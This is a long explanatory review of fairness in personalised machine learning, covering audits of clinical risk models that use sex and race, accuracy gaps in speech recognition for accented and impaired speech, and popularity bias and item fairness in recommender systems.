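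On these new patients, adding the attributes raised overall error in four of the six datasets and lowered it in only one, by 0.3 points. So in most of the datasets, no larger gain for other patients offset the harm to the groups that did worse, and the developer could have dropped the attributes without losing accuracy.

The count of violations is only a rough guide to how common the problem is. The heart disease dataset had 181 patients, which leaves about 36 for testing across four groups. The study also used a 10% significance level, at which six independent tests, one per group, would flag at least one group 47% of the time even if personalisation made no difference to any of them. A full audit of six groups needs 36 tests, six for rationality and 30 for envy-freeness, so Suriyakumar and colleagues advise correcting for the number of tests.

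They also tried random forests, neural networks and two other ways of using the attributes, but no combination avoided violations everywhere. In one dataset of patients with heart failure so severe that their organs got too little blood, the standard set-up harmed older men. Giving each combination of age and sex its own effect fixed this but harmed older women instead.

### Race in a kidney-injury model

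Suriyakumar and colleagues also audited a model that used sex, race and 78 other inputs to predict death among 2,066 intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis for acute kidney injury. About half of the patients died. For each group, the table shows the model's error rate and how much it improved on the generic model. It also shows how much a separate model trained only on that group's data improved on the generic model. Gains are in percentage points, and a negative gain means harm.

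| Group | Error, personalised model | Gain, personalised model | Gain, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| White women | 21.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Women of other races | 20.4% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| White men | 21.9% | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Men of other races | 25.3% | −1.9 | 1.3 |

Including sex and race made predictions worse for Black men and for men of other races. The simplest fix is to use the generic model for those two groups, which removes the harm without changing anyone else's predictions. Separate models would improve predictions more for both groups, especially for Black men. White men get the most accurate predictions from the shared personalised model, so accuracy is highest when different groups use different models.

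Black women had the most to gain from a separate model, because the personalised one was wrong about them more than half the time. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the test set had only about 413 patients across all six groups. A hospital that used the same test results to pick each group's best model and to measure the benefit would also overstate that benefit, so it should choose the models with one set of patients and evaluate them with another.

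The audit is relevant to a long-running argument over race correction, the practice of adjusting a medical formula for the patient's race. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, which urged doctors to check whether such corrections rest on robust evidence. A fair use audit can supply some of that evidence by showing whether the correction helps each racial group the formula distinguishes. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a model should use race only if there is evidence of a gain. Even then, they warn, race may stand in for social causes of illness, and attributing differences between groups to race can distract from those causes. They still want hospitals to record race, because nobody can measure a model's accuracy for each racial group without it.

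An audit of this kind can't settle every dispute over race correction. It requires a recorded outcome, such as death, to check predictions against. The lung-function equations define what reading counts as normal, so there is no error rate to compare. An audit can also mislead if it uses the wrong outcome. The tool that predicted medical spending could have passed a fair use test on spending while still underestimating how ill Black patients were. Comparing accuracy may also miss a correction's main effect, which in the cancer study by Zink and colleagues was to change who would be called first for screening.

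### Separate models and small groups

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) describes how to train a separate classifier on each group, so that each model can weight the inputs to suit its group. This guarantees fair use on the training data if all the models are of the same type and training finds the best fit, because no other model of that type can then fit a group better than the group's own model.

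The guarantee does not extend to new patients, because a separate model has much less data to learn from. The apnoea records include 48 women under 30. With a fifth held out for testing, a separate model for them would have to be fitted to 38 patients using about 26 inputs, so its weights could easily reflect chance patterns. Training one model on everyone avoids much of this problem by using data from other groups too, which helps as long as the groups are similar.

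The six-dataset study shows both effects. In the apnoea data, separate logistic regressions lowered overall error by 7 points compared with the generic model but raised one group's error by 7.8 points. Among 7,797 intensive-care patients grouped by age and HIV status, separate models lowered overall error by 0.4 points but raised one group's error by 23.3 points. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found a similar limit in medical images. Separate classifiers did well where the groups were balanced, but they did not beat the ordinary model on HAM10000, a collection of skin images, with patients grouped by either gender or age.

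All these methods need to know each patient's group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes an algorithm that does not need this information. The algorithm divides people into groups itself and trains a classifier for each group, with the aim that every group should prefer its own classifier.

### Letting patients withhold data

Patients could also decide whether to supply an attribute. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduces systems that show patients how much accuracy they can expect to gain by answering a question, and give the generic model's prediction to anyone who declines. In the 101-person example, young women and older men would decline and everyone else would accept, so errors would fall to zero. The systems also drop questions that don't reliably improve accuracy. In one version for intensive care,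 HIV-positive patients over 30 can provide their age, which reduces their error by an estimated 21.5 points, but the system doesn't use the age of younger HIV-positive patients.

Joren and colleagues tested this on six clinical datasets, assuming that people disclose an attribute whenever it improves predictions for their group. In the apnoea data, letting people opt out reduced error only from 29.1% to 28.9%. When the system could also choose among several models for each group, error fell to 24.1%, so most of the improvement came from better-fitting models. The more flexible systems had the lowest overall error on all six datasets, but on one dataset, predictions for a group were still significantly worse than under the generic model. Joren and colleagues used existing records and left it to later studies to test whether real patients would understand the displayed gains and act on them.

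Developers sometimes guess a missing attribute from the patient's other data. A correct guess gives a patient who opted out the predictions she was trying to avoid, and a wrong one gives her predictions meant for another group. In the intensive-care dataset with age and HIV status, guessing both attributes raised one model's error from 20.7% to 29.4%.

Opting out also affects later versions of the model. If some groups decline more often than others, the data a hospital collects while using the model will under-represent them, and a model retrained on that data may serve them worse. Joren and colleagues suggest asking patients separately whether they would volunteer their data to improve the system.

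### How many attributes a dataset can support

All these remedies depend on knowing which groups gain, and that takes a large number of patients. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculated how many. They consider an analyst who must decide between two possibilities: either at least one group gets no benefit from personalisation, or every group gains at least ε. The analyst would be wrong half the time by guessing. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵏ groups, assumed equal in size. For a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, no test can keep the risk of error down to 25% in the worst case unless each group has at least

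m = ln(1 + 2ᵏ) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. With two attributes, such as sex and whether the patient is over 60, verifying a gain of one percentage point takes about 16,100 people in each of the four groups, or 64,000 in total. Verifying a gain of five points takes only about 645 per group. An analyst with 100 patients and one attribute who is looking for a one-point gain has a worst-case risk of error above 40%, which is little better than guessing.

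Each additional attribute doubles the number of groups, so the number of records required soon exceeds any possible dataset. Seventeen attributes would create 131,072 groups. Records on all eight billion people would provide about 61,000 per group, roughly half of what a one-point gain requires.

Cornelis and colleagues applied the calculation to a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay more than three days. Adding age and race improved accuracy for both White age groups and reduced it for both non-White ones. The largest change was among non-White patients aged 18 to 45, whose error rate rose by 2.16 percentage points, or 15 extra errors among 696 people. The researchers set the smallest worthwhile gain at 0.2 points, and at that threshold the worst-case risk of error exceeded 40%. They concluded that the data could not show whether personalisation helped or harmed,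 and that the hospital would probably keep the generic model.

This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the personalised and generic models give different predictions for every patient, when in practice they may agree about most. If they differed on one patient in 20, the same calculation would require about a twentieth as many people. How strongly the 15 extra errors suggest harm also depends on how many predictions changed. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if only 15 changed and all of them became wrong, but it could easily explain the result if 100 improved and 115 got worse. A hospital can count the changed predictions before deciding that a check is impossible.

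Predicting a quantity can make verification easier. When the model predicted the length of stay itself, all four groups gained, and the calculated minimum risk of error was below 5%. An estimate in days can improve slightly for each patient, and small, consistent improvements are easier to distinguish from chance than changes in whether a yes-or-no prediction is right.

### What fair use leaves out

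Fair use concerns averages, so personalisation can improve predictions for a group overall while making them worse for many of its members. More accurate models would not entirely remove this problem. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) found that even models that perform very well across a population often leave much uncertainty about a single patient's risk. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend telling patients how much personalisation changes their own prediction, as well as the average gain for their group.

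The rationality standard also sets no limit on the gap between groups. A generic model always meets it, however inaccurate the model is for some people, because it uses no personal data and is therefore compared only with itself. In the kidney-injury audit, the personalised model met the standard for both Black and White women, but its error rate was 55.5% for Black women and 21.9% for White women. A separate model would reduce the error for Black women to about 26% if the measured gain held up on new patients, but the standard does not require the hospital to use one.

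## Speech recognition for voices missing from the data

Speech recognisers turn audio into text for dictation, captions and voice assistants. They learn from recordings paired with transcripts and make far more mistakes with voices that rarely appear in those recordings. Adding a patient's sex or race to a clinical score sometimes made predictions worse, but retraining a recogniser on a user's own speech usually helps a great deal. The harder problems are getting the recordings and deciding who should have to make them.

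### Word error rate and the 2020 audit

The standard measure is word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser replaced (S), dropped (D) or added (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a speaker who asks "how do you spell exercise" in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word out of five, an error rate of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which replaces one word and drops another, for a rate of 40%. The second transcript has twice the error rate but keeps the meaning much better. Some studies count characters instead of words, which usually gives a lower rate because a wrong word may have only one wrong letter.

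Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They matched the excerpts by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers, and the gap was large for every system. The error rate exceeded 0.5, a level at which a transcript could be considered unusable, for 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts and 1.6% of the White speakers'.

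To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues separately examined the two main parts of a recogniser of that period, an acoustic model that interprets sounds and a language model that estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words that each group used, so vocabulary did not explain the gap. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, but the Black speakers' sentences were on average easier to predict with three public ones. The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that Black and White speakers had said in identical words. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers, which suggested that the acoustic models were the cause, probably because they had been trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

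The Black speakers in that study lived in the eastern United States and the White speakers in California, so regional accents could have contributed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) avoids this problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across four commercial systems, average error was 15% for White speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. IBM's system had a 21% error rate for both Black and White speakers, but the other three had different error rates for the two groups.

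### Accents and impaired speech in newer systems

The best systems now average about 4.4% error on standard tests, with about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether this progress has reached people with less common accents by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream US English. The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it grew again with the most recent releases.

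Error rates for the less common accents also varied more between systems. In one set, error for speakers with an accent influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between an OpenAI model and the next release in the series, from Meta. The two models are separate products, and Meta had built its model to cover more than 1,000 languages. A developer could easily miss such a failure, because only 12 of the 61 tests in the technical reports on these systems considered accent diversity at all.

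Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, also found that larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to two features of the dialect did not consistently shrink. These features were a shortened word ending ("tes'" for "test") and a missing "is" or "are" ("She happy"). The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the shortened ending did. This is compatible with the 2020 finding by Koenecke and colleagues that grammar did not explain the racial gap. In the excerpts they coded by hand, pronunciation features occurred seven times as often as grammatical ones, so a grammatical feature can cause serious errors where it occurs and still have little effect on the average.

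Gaps between languages and dialects can be even larger. Eleven dictation systems tested in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) had error rates between 48.8% and 61.8% on Emirati Arabic, but below 5% on several European languages. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of those errors may only be different spellings of the right word. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that word error rate cannot measure complete exclusion, because a system that doesn't support Wolof or Igbo produces no transcript to score.

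Speech recognition accuracy for people with speech impairments depends heavily on how severe the impairment is. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. The leading services had error rates of 1% to 2% for mild cases, but every service got more than half the words wrong for severe cases. The recordings came from just eight people, four of them with severe dysarthria, so the figures could differ for other speakers.

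### Adding missing voices to the shared model

The direct remedy is to collect speech from people whom the shared model serves badly. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois with five technology companies, records people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease that weakens the muscles. For a 2025 competition, it used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people, releasing part and keeping the rest for testing. Zheng and colleagues report that the best entry had a word error rate of 8.1% on new speakers, compared with 17.8% for an untuned Whisper, OpenAI's public recogniser. The training data was still unbalanced, with 73% of the audio coming from people with Parkinson's, whom the project had recruited first.

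By 2026 a competitor could train on about 950 hours from more than 1,100 people. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, used these recordings to fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on new data. They grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, then measured the public model before and after tuning. These are character error rates on sentences absent from the training data:

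| Whisper's error for the speaker | Speakers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Tuning removed 20% of the errors in the top row and 41% in the bottom row. It helped the worst-served speakers most, but nearly a third of their characters were still wrong. Tests that reuse training sentences can understate the remaining error. For new speakers, the tuned model's error was 2.6% on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 6.4% on new sentences.

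Adding impaired speech to the training data need not make a model worse for other speakers. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added about 1,000 hours of it to roughly 100,000 hours of other recordings when training a Google model. At the best setting, the word error rate fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for mild impairments and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones, while the rate for ordinary US English stayed at 13.5%. Giving the new recordings far too much weight made the model slightly worse for typical speakers and raised the error rate for people with mild impairments to 15.1%, above the original 10.7%.

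The same remedy works for dialects. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes a project by Madden and colleagues that collected 42.58 hours of Jamaican Patois. The largest Whisper model got 89% of the words wrong before tuning, and a smaller version tuned on the new recordings got 30% wrong. Madden and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, which predicts that doubling the amount of speech would lower error by about 17%, and doubling the model size by about 16%.

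### Tuning a model to one speaker

The other remedy fine-tunes a copy of the shared model on one person's speech. Google's Project Euphonia collected more than 1,300 hours of speech from over 1,000 people with speech impairments and used the recordings to test this approach. Tobin and Tomanek's *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) describes models tuned for each of 195 speakers on 10 to 250 of that speaker's recordings. Fifty recordings amount to about 3.6 minutes of speech, and 250 to about 18 minutes. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that most participants reached usable accuracy with three to four minutes. However, the study included only people who had already made more than 1,000 recordings, which leaves out those who find recording hardest.

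Tobin and colleagues compared the two remedies on a small model. Its word error rate on impaired speech was 38.2% at first, 26.4% after they added other people's impaired speech to the training data, and 11.3% after they tuned it to each speaker. A much larger shared model trained on the same kind of data reached 17.5%, so better shared models have narrowed the gap with personalised ones but not closed it.

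Later projects have tuned larger models with more recorded speech. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, tuned Whisper to his own Portuguese with 765 recordings totalling 3 hours and 22 minutes. On 100 new sentences written by his colleague, word error fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado now uses the model in a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice, although it does noticeably worse in noisy places. For another speaker with dysarthria, Huber and Kernahan (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, reached 15.8% error with 1.4 hours of recordings. Using 22.5 hours, about sixteen times as much, reduced the error by only about a third, to 10.7%.

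Some people still can't get a usable recogniser from either remedy. Tobin and colleagues note that recording even a small amount of speech is hard for people whose condition affects their literacy, dexterity, cognition or stamina. They also warn that a personal model can lose accuracy over time, so the user may need to record again. A language with no recogniser has no shared model to tune.

### How far to move from the shared model

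With only a few recordings, a personal model may learn accidents of those recordings instead of the person's usual speech. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, express the compromise as a formula. They designed it for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together without pooling their data. Each device sends back changes to the model's parameters and keeps the data itself. If w stands for the parameters of the shared model and v for those of one user's model, Ditto chooses the v that minimises

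F(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²

F(v) is the error on the user's own data, and ‖v − w‖² is the squared distance between the parameters of the user's model and those of the shared model. At λ = 0 the second term disappears, so each user gets a model trained only on their own data, which has the same weakness as a separate clinical model for a small group. As λ grows, the penalty for differing from the shared model increases, until every user effectively has the shared model.

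For example, suppose a model has just one parameter, the typical pause between a speaker's words. The shared value is 200 milliseconds, but the pauses in one user's recordings average 400. If F(v) is half the squared distance from the user's average, the formula is smallest at

v = (400 + λ × 200)/(1 + λ)

Li and colleagues calculated the best λ for a simple problem of this kind. If no device sends false data, it is σ²/(nτ²), where n is the number of examples from the user, σ² is the variance among one user's examples, and τ² is the variance between users. If σ² is 25 times τ², a user with five examples needs λ = 5, which gives 233 milliseconds, and a user with 100 examples needs λ = 0.25, which gives 360 milliseconds. With only five examples, the long pauses could easily be chance, so it is safer to stay near the shared value. In this problem, setting λ by the formula gives both the lowest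 average error and the most even results across users.

This λ is the best choice on average, but it can work badly for someone with unusual speech. If the user's typical pause is 400 milliseconds, the model tuned on five examples is off by 167 milliseconds. Training the shared model on more people with similar speech would bring its value closer to 400 and reduce that error, so collecting varied speech makes personal tuning work better for people with few recordings.

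Li and colleagues tested Ditto on images, not speech, and measured fairness by the standard deviation of accuracy across devices. On handwritten characters, the shared model averaged 80.4% with a standard deviation of 11 points. Models trained on each device's data alone averaged 62.8% with a standard deviation of 15, and Ditto averaged 83.4% with 9. On pictures of clothing, Ditto raised the average from 91.1% to 94.3% and cut the standard deviation from 8 points to 6. Levelling down can't explain the more even results, because average accuracy rose, but these figures don't show what happened to the worst-served user. A separate comparison on the characters included ordinary fine-tuning, the method used in the speech projects. Fine-tuning averaged 81.5% with a standard deviation of 9, against 83.6% and 10 for Ditto. Most of the fairness benefit therefore seems to come from personalisation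 in general, not from Ditto's formula.

Ditto had a clearer advantage when some devices supplied false data. Li and colleagues compared it with a method that trains one shared model but gives extra weight to devices with high error, a softer form of a max-min objective. When a fifth of the devices had false labels, that method's accuracy on clothing fell from 90.9% to 75.1%, because the false labels raised those devices' error and so gave them extra weight. Ditto's accuracy stayed at about 94%.

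### Who does the work of correction

With personal tuning, the people a recogniser has failed have to help repair it. Condado and Lobo acknowledge that people without a speech disability can use Whisper immediately, while those with a speech disability must first customise it and may have to give a company recordings that reveal a health condition. They avoided the privacy risk by training and running the model on Condado's own computer. But Condado is a researcher who writes software, and they have yet to show that people without that expertise can repeat the process.

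One reply is that these users already do extra work to be understood. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes people who slow down, change their pronunciation or swap words when they talk to speech systems, and calls this a form of emotional labour. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered". A few minutes of recording could be less tiring than years of repeating oneself. That may be a good reason for a user to accept personal tuning, but it doesn't excuse a company for not collecting the speech beforehand when it could have.

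Building a shared model also requires people with impairments to record their speech. Nguyen and colleagues used 950 hours of recordings, or roughly 50 minutes per contributor, while three or four minutes can be enough for a personal model. But recordings for a shared model also help people who never make any, whereas personal tuning requires every user to record their own speech. The features of African American English follow regular patterns across many speakers, so it would be hard to justify asking each speaker to train a separate model. The case for personal tuning is much stronger for people with severe dysarthria, because shared models still get so much of their speech wrong.

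Listeners could also take on some of the work. *EvolveCaptions* describes a system in which hearing people correct the captions of a deaf or hard-of-hearing person's speech during a conversation, and the speaker only records short prompts for tuning the model. Condado and Lobo speculate that people who hear Condado's voice followed by the app's clear version will gradually learn to understand him without the app, as his family and friends already do.

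## Recommending films, music and research papers

Most people can use a speech recogniser without personal tuning, but film and music services personalise every list of recommendations from the start. They use other people's data to do this, so the quality of one user's recommendations depends on how many others share that user's tastes.

### How other people's choices shape a list

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from other people's ratings, plays or clicks. Matrix factorisation is one way to do it, and nearest-neighbour methods are simpler. A nearest-neighbour method might find the 50 users whose ratings most resemble a viewer's, count how many of them liked each film she hasn't seen, and rank the films by that count.

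Counting in this way leads to popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to show already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. If 40% of all users like a blockbuster, about 20 of any 50 people will like it, even if they have nothing else in common with the viewer. A film that 2% of users like gets an average of one vote from 50 people, so to tie with the blockbuster it must be 20 times as popular among her neighbours as among all users. That can happen if hundreds of people share her tastes. But if only five other users like Hungarian animation, they can give a Hungarian animated film at most five votes. The other 45 neighbours resemble her mainly because they have seen the same hits, and their votes fill her list with more hits.

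People with short histories get worse recommendations for another reason. A newcomer who has rated only three films matches thousands of users about equally well, so the neighbours the system picks for her are close to a random sample, and her recommendations are close to a list of the most popular films. That list suits newcomers with mainstream tastes but not those with unusual tastes.

### Early studies of who gets worse lists

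*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared recommenders' accuracy across demographic groups, whereas researchers used to report one average for all users. It used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Accuracy differed between men and women for both films and music, and between age groups for one of the two. Larger groups got more accurate recommendations in some comparisons but not all, so a shortage of data about small groups could not explain every gap.

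*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) repeated the study and found better results for users from countries with more people in the data. How much someone used the service and how popular their choices were both strongly predicted accuracy, and both varied between demographic groups. Differences in habits can therefore create a gap in accuracy between groups, even if the recommender has no data on age or sex.

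Tailoring a recommender to demographic groups had mixed results, as it did with clinical scores. In *Listening Analysis and Music Recommendation Tailored to the Young*, Schedl and Bauer (2019) tailored Last.fm recommendations to each age group. Accuracy improved for every group up to age 18 and fell for adults.

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) grouped users by their interest in popular films. They used MovieLens 1M, which has about a million ratings of some 3,900 films by 6,040 people, and counted the 20% of films with the most ratings as popular. The fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their histories were "niche" users, and more than half of the films they had rated were unpopular. The fifth with the largest share were "blockbuster" users, whose histories averaged over 85% popular films. The rest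 were "diverse" users. Four standard algorithms, tuned to similar accuracy, then recommended ten films to each user.

The researchers compared the recommended films with each group's history, using a measure now known as popularity lift:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

A film's popularity here is the share of all users who have rated it. Niche users had the highest lift under every algorithm, and almost all their recommendations were popular films.

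Niche users have a higher popularity lift partly because lift is calculated relative to the popularity of the films in a user's history. Suppose the average recommended film has ratings from 30% of users. If the average is 10% for the films in niche users' histories and 25% for those in blockbuster users' histories, the lift is 2 for niche users and 0.2 for blockbuster users, although both groups received equally popular films. A service that showed everyone the same chart would always have its highest lift among niche users. That would be a failure to personalise, but lift alone cannot show whether niche users disliked the films. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) also measured accuracy, and found that most algorithms gave less accurate lists to readers with niche or diverse tastes. Unpopular books made up at least 20% of the history of about 83% of readers,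 so readers with these tastes were not a small minority.

The niche users in the film study also had the longest rating histories, because there are few popular films and people who rate many films eventually run out of popular ones. Collecting more ratings from each user therefore helps newcomers but may do little for people with rare tastes.

### Popular items also get higher ratings

People mostly rate things they like, a pattern called positivity bias. Mansoury and colleagues found that the high ratings were concentrated on popular items in all four of their datasets, which covered films, books, restaurants and local businesses. A recommender trained on such ratings therefore has more data about popular items, and more favourable data.

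To isolate the effect of the high ratings, they changed the top ratings of the most popular items from 5 to 1 and retrained a matrix factorisation model. Each item kept the same number of ratings. As they extended the change from 1% of items to 50%, more of the catalogue appeared in users' lists and exposure became more even, but accuracy fell. The fall may overstate the harm to users, because the test data were also skewed towards popular items.

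No service would falsify ratings in this way, so Mansoury and colleagues also tested a milder correction, which replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. They sort an item's n ratings from lowest to highest and calculate

percentile = 100 × position/(n + 1)

with tied ratings all taking the last position in the tie. Suppose a popular film has the ratings 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a less popular one has 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. A 4 becomes 30 for the popular film and 80 for the other, while a 5 becomes 90 for both. The popular film thus loses most of the benefit of ratings that are high by ordinary standards but low for that film.

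Across six algorithms and the four datasets, this almost always spread recommendations over more items. In many cases accuracy also rose, but in others it fell by varying amounts. With a nearest-neighbour method on MovieLens, the number of different films recommended rose by 48% and the number of unpopular ones by 85%, but nDCG fell by 7.6%. nDCG is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a user likes are near the top of the list. With a matrix factorisation method on local businesses, nDCG fell by only 1.2%, and the two counts rose by 17% and 19%. These counts don't measure whether the items were recommended to people who would enjoy them. Percentiles also discard some information about quality, because a film that nearly everyone loves gets much the same range of scores as a mediocre one.

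### Matching a list to the user's own tastes

A recommender can also misrepresent a user with several tastes. Suppose 70% of the films a viewer watches are action films and 30% are romances. If the system picks the ten films she is most likely to watch, all ten may be action films. Calibrated recommendation, an earlier idea that Abdollahpouri and colleagues built on, requires the list to match the user's own proportions, here seven action films and three romances. This requirement is different from the calibration of risk scores.

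Developers can meet it by re-ranking. The recommender produces a long list, and a second program chooses from it the ten films that maximise

(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × mismatch

where a larger λ gives more weight to the user's mix of tastes. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, use a common measure of mismatch:

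mismatch = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g)/q(g))

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. For the viewer above, suppose the chance that she watches each of the ten best action films runs from 0.50 down to 0.41 in steps of 0.01, and the chances for the three best romances are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36. Re-ranking then has these effects:

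| List | Mismatch | Films she is expected to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 action films | 1.13 | 4.55 |
| 9 action films, 1 romance | 0.15 | 4.54 |
| 8 action films, 2 romances | 0.03 | 4.50 |
| 7 action films, 3 romances | 0 | 4.43 |

Adding the first romance removes most of the mismatch and barely reduces the number of films she would watch. A perfect match reduces that number by 2.6%. The loss is larger if the system predicts little interest in the minority taste. If it gave her a 0.20 chance of watching each romance, a perfect match would reduce the number by 14.5%. But a system with little data on romances may underestimate how much she'd enjoy them, in which case the true loss is smaller than the calculated one.

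Accuracy and a faithful mix can also conflict in practice. In experiments by Parsarad and Wagner, more accurate models tended to have a larger mismatch. Mansoury and colleagues tested re-ranking methods that spread exposure over more items, starting from lists of 20, 50 or 100 candidates. Longer lists allowed more variety but lowered accuracy, because the methods could pick items that the recommender had ranked far down. One method also took 3.7 times as long with 100 films as with 20. Better training data reduced the need for long lists. The FairMatch method put 33.5% of the catalogue in at least one user's list, with an nDCG of 0.11, when it chose from 20 films ranked by a model trained on percentiles. It reached 25.3%, with an nDCG of 0.068, when it chose from 100 films ranked by a model trained on raw ratings.

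*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) tries to match each user's taste for popular or obscure items instead of her taste in genres. The method takes the median popularity of a user's recommendations and calculates what share of her history is less popular. If the share is 50%, the recommendations and her history have the same median popularity. At 80% her recommendations are too popular, and at 30% they are too obscure.

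Schirmer and colleagues' correction changes the model's internal values while it makes recommendations. They first give the model artificial histories containing only popular items, then others containing only obscure ones. The difference between the average internal values in the two cases gives a direction that represents popularity. For each real user, the system estimates the mismatch and shifts the values along that direction, towards popular or obscure items as needed. The recommender does not need retraining, and they report that the correction improved the match while preserving the quality of recommendations.

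They tested four datasets, covering films, beers and places visited in Tokyo. On three of them, the uncorrected recommender favoured items that were less popular than those in users' histories, so methods that gave everyone less popular recommendations made the mismatch worse. The earlier film study found the opposite bias, but it used older algorithms and compared averages, which a few very popular films can dominate. A developer therefore needs to check the direction of the bias before correcting it.

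A list that matches the user's history reflects their taste only as accurately as the history does. Someone who watched hits because the service offered little else will be recommended more hits, so even a perfect match would preserve the effect of the earlier bias.

### Fairness to authors and artists

Recommendations also affect the people who create the films, music and papers. Item-side fairness is mostly about how much exposure their work receives. Exposure can determine their income, because streaming services typically pay creators according to how much people watch or listen to their work. Schirmer and colleagues note that popularity bias reinforces the under-representation of female artists.

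Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, studied what users lose when a service guarantees something to every item. In their model, the system shows each user one item, chosen at random with set probabilities. Let wᵢⱼ be the utility of showing item j to user i, such as the chance that she reads a paper, and let ρᵢⱼ be the probability that the system shows it to her. The user and the item benefit equally from a successful match. Each side's normalised utility is its expected result divided by the best result it could have:

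Uᵢ = Σⱼ ρᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / maxⱼ wᵢⱼ (user i)

Iⱼ = Σᵢ ρᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (item j)

A user does best if she always gets her favourite item, and an item does best if every user gets it. The item-side requirement is a max-min objective, which makes the lowest Iⱼ as high as possible. Among the policies that achieve this, the system picks the one with the highest minimum Uᵢ. The price of fairness is the fraction by which the item-side requirement lowers this minimum. Without the requirement, every user gets her favourite and the minimum Uᵢ is 1, so the price of fairness is 1 minus the minimum Uᵢ with the requirement in place.

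Suppose there are two papers and every user has a utility of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Full item fairness shows each paper half the time, which gives each user 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. That is 56% of their best result of 0.9, so the price of fairness is 44%. If instead half the users prefer each paper, the system can show everyone their favourite. Both papers then get 90% of their own best result, and the price is zero. With an 80:20 split, full item fairness shows users in the majority the less popular paper about 22% of the time. Their utility falls to 81% of their best result, while users in the minority lose nothing.

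Without the normalisation in this example, the system would have to show the second paper 90% of the time to give both papers equal utility, because users like it much less. Each user would then get only 0.2 of the utility of her best result.

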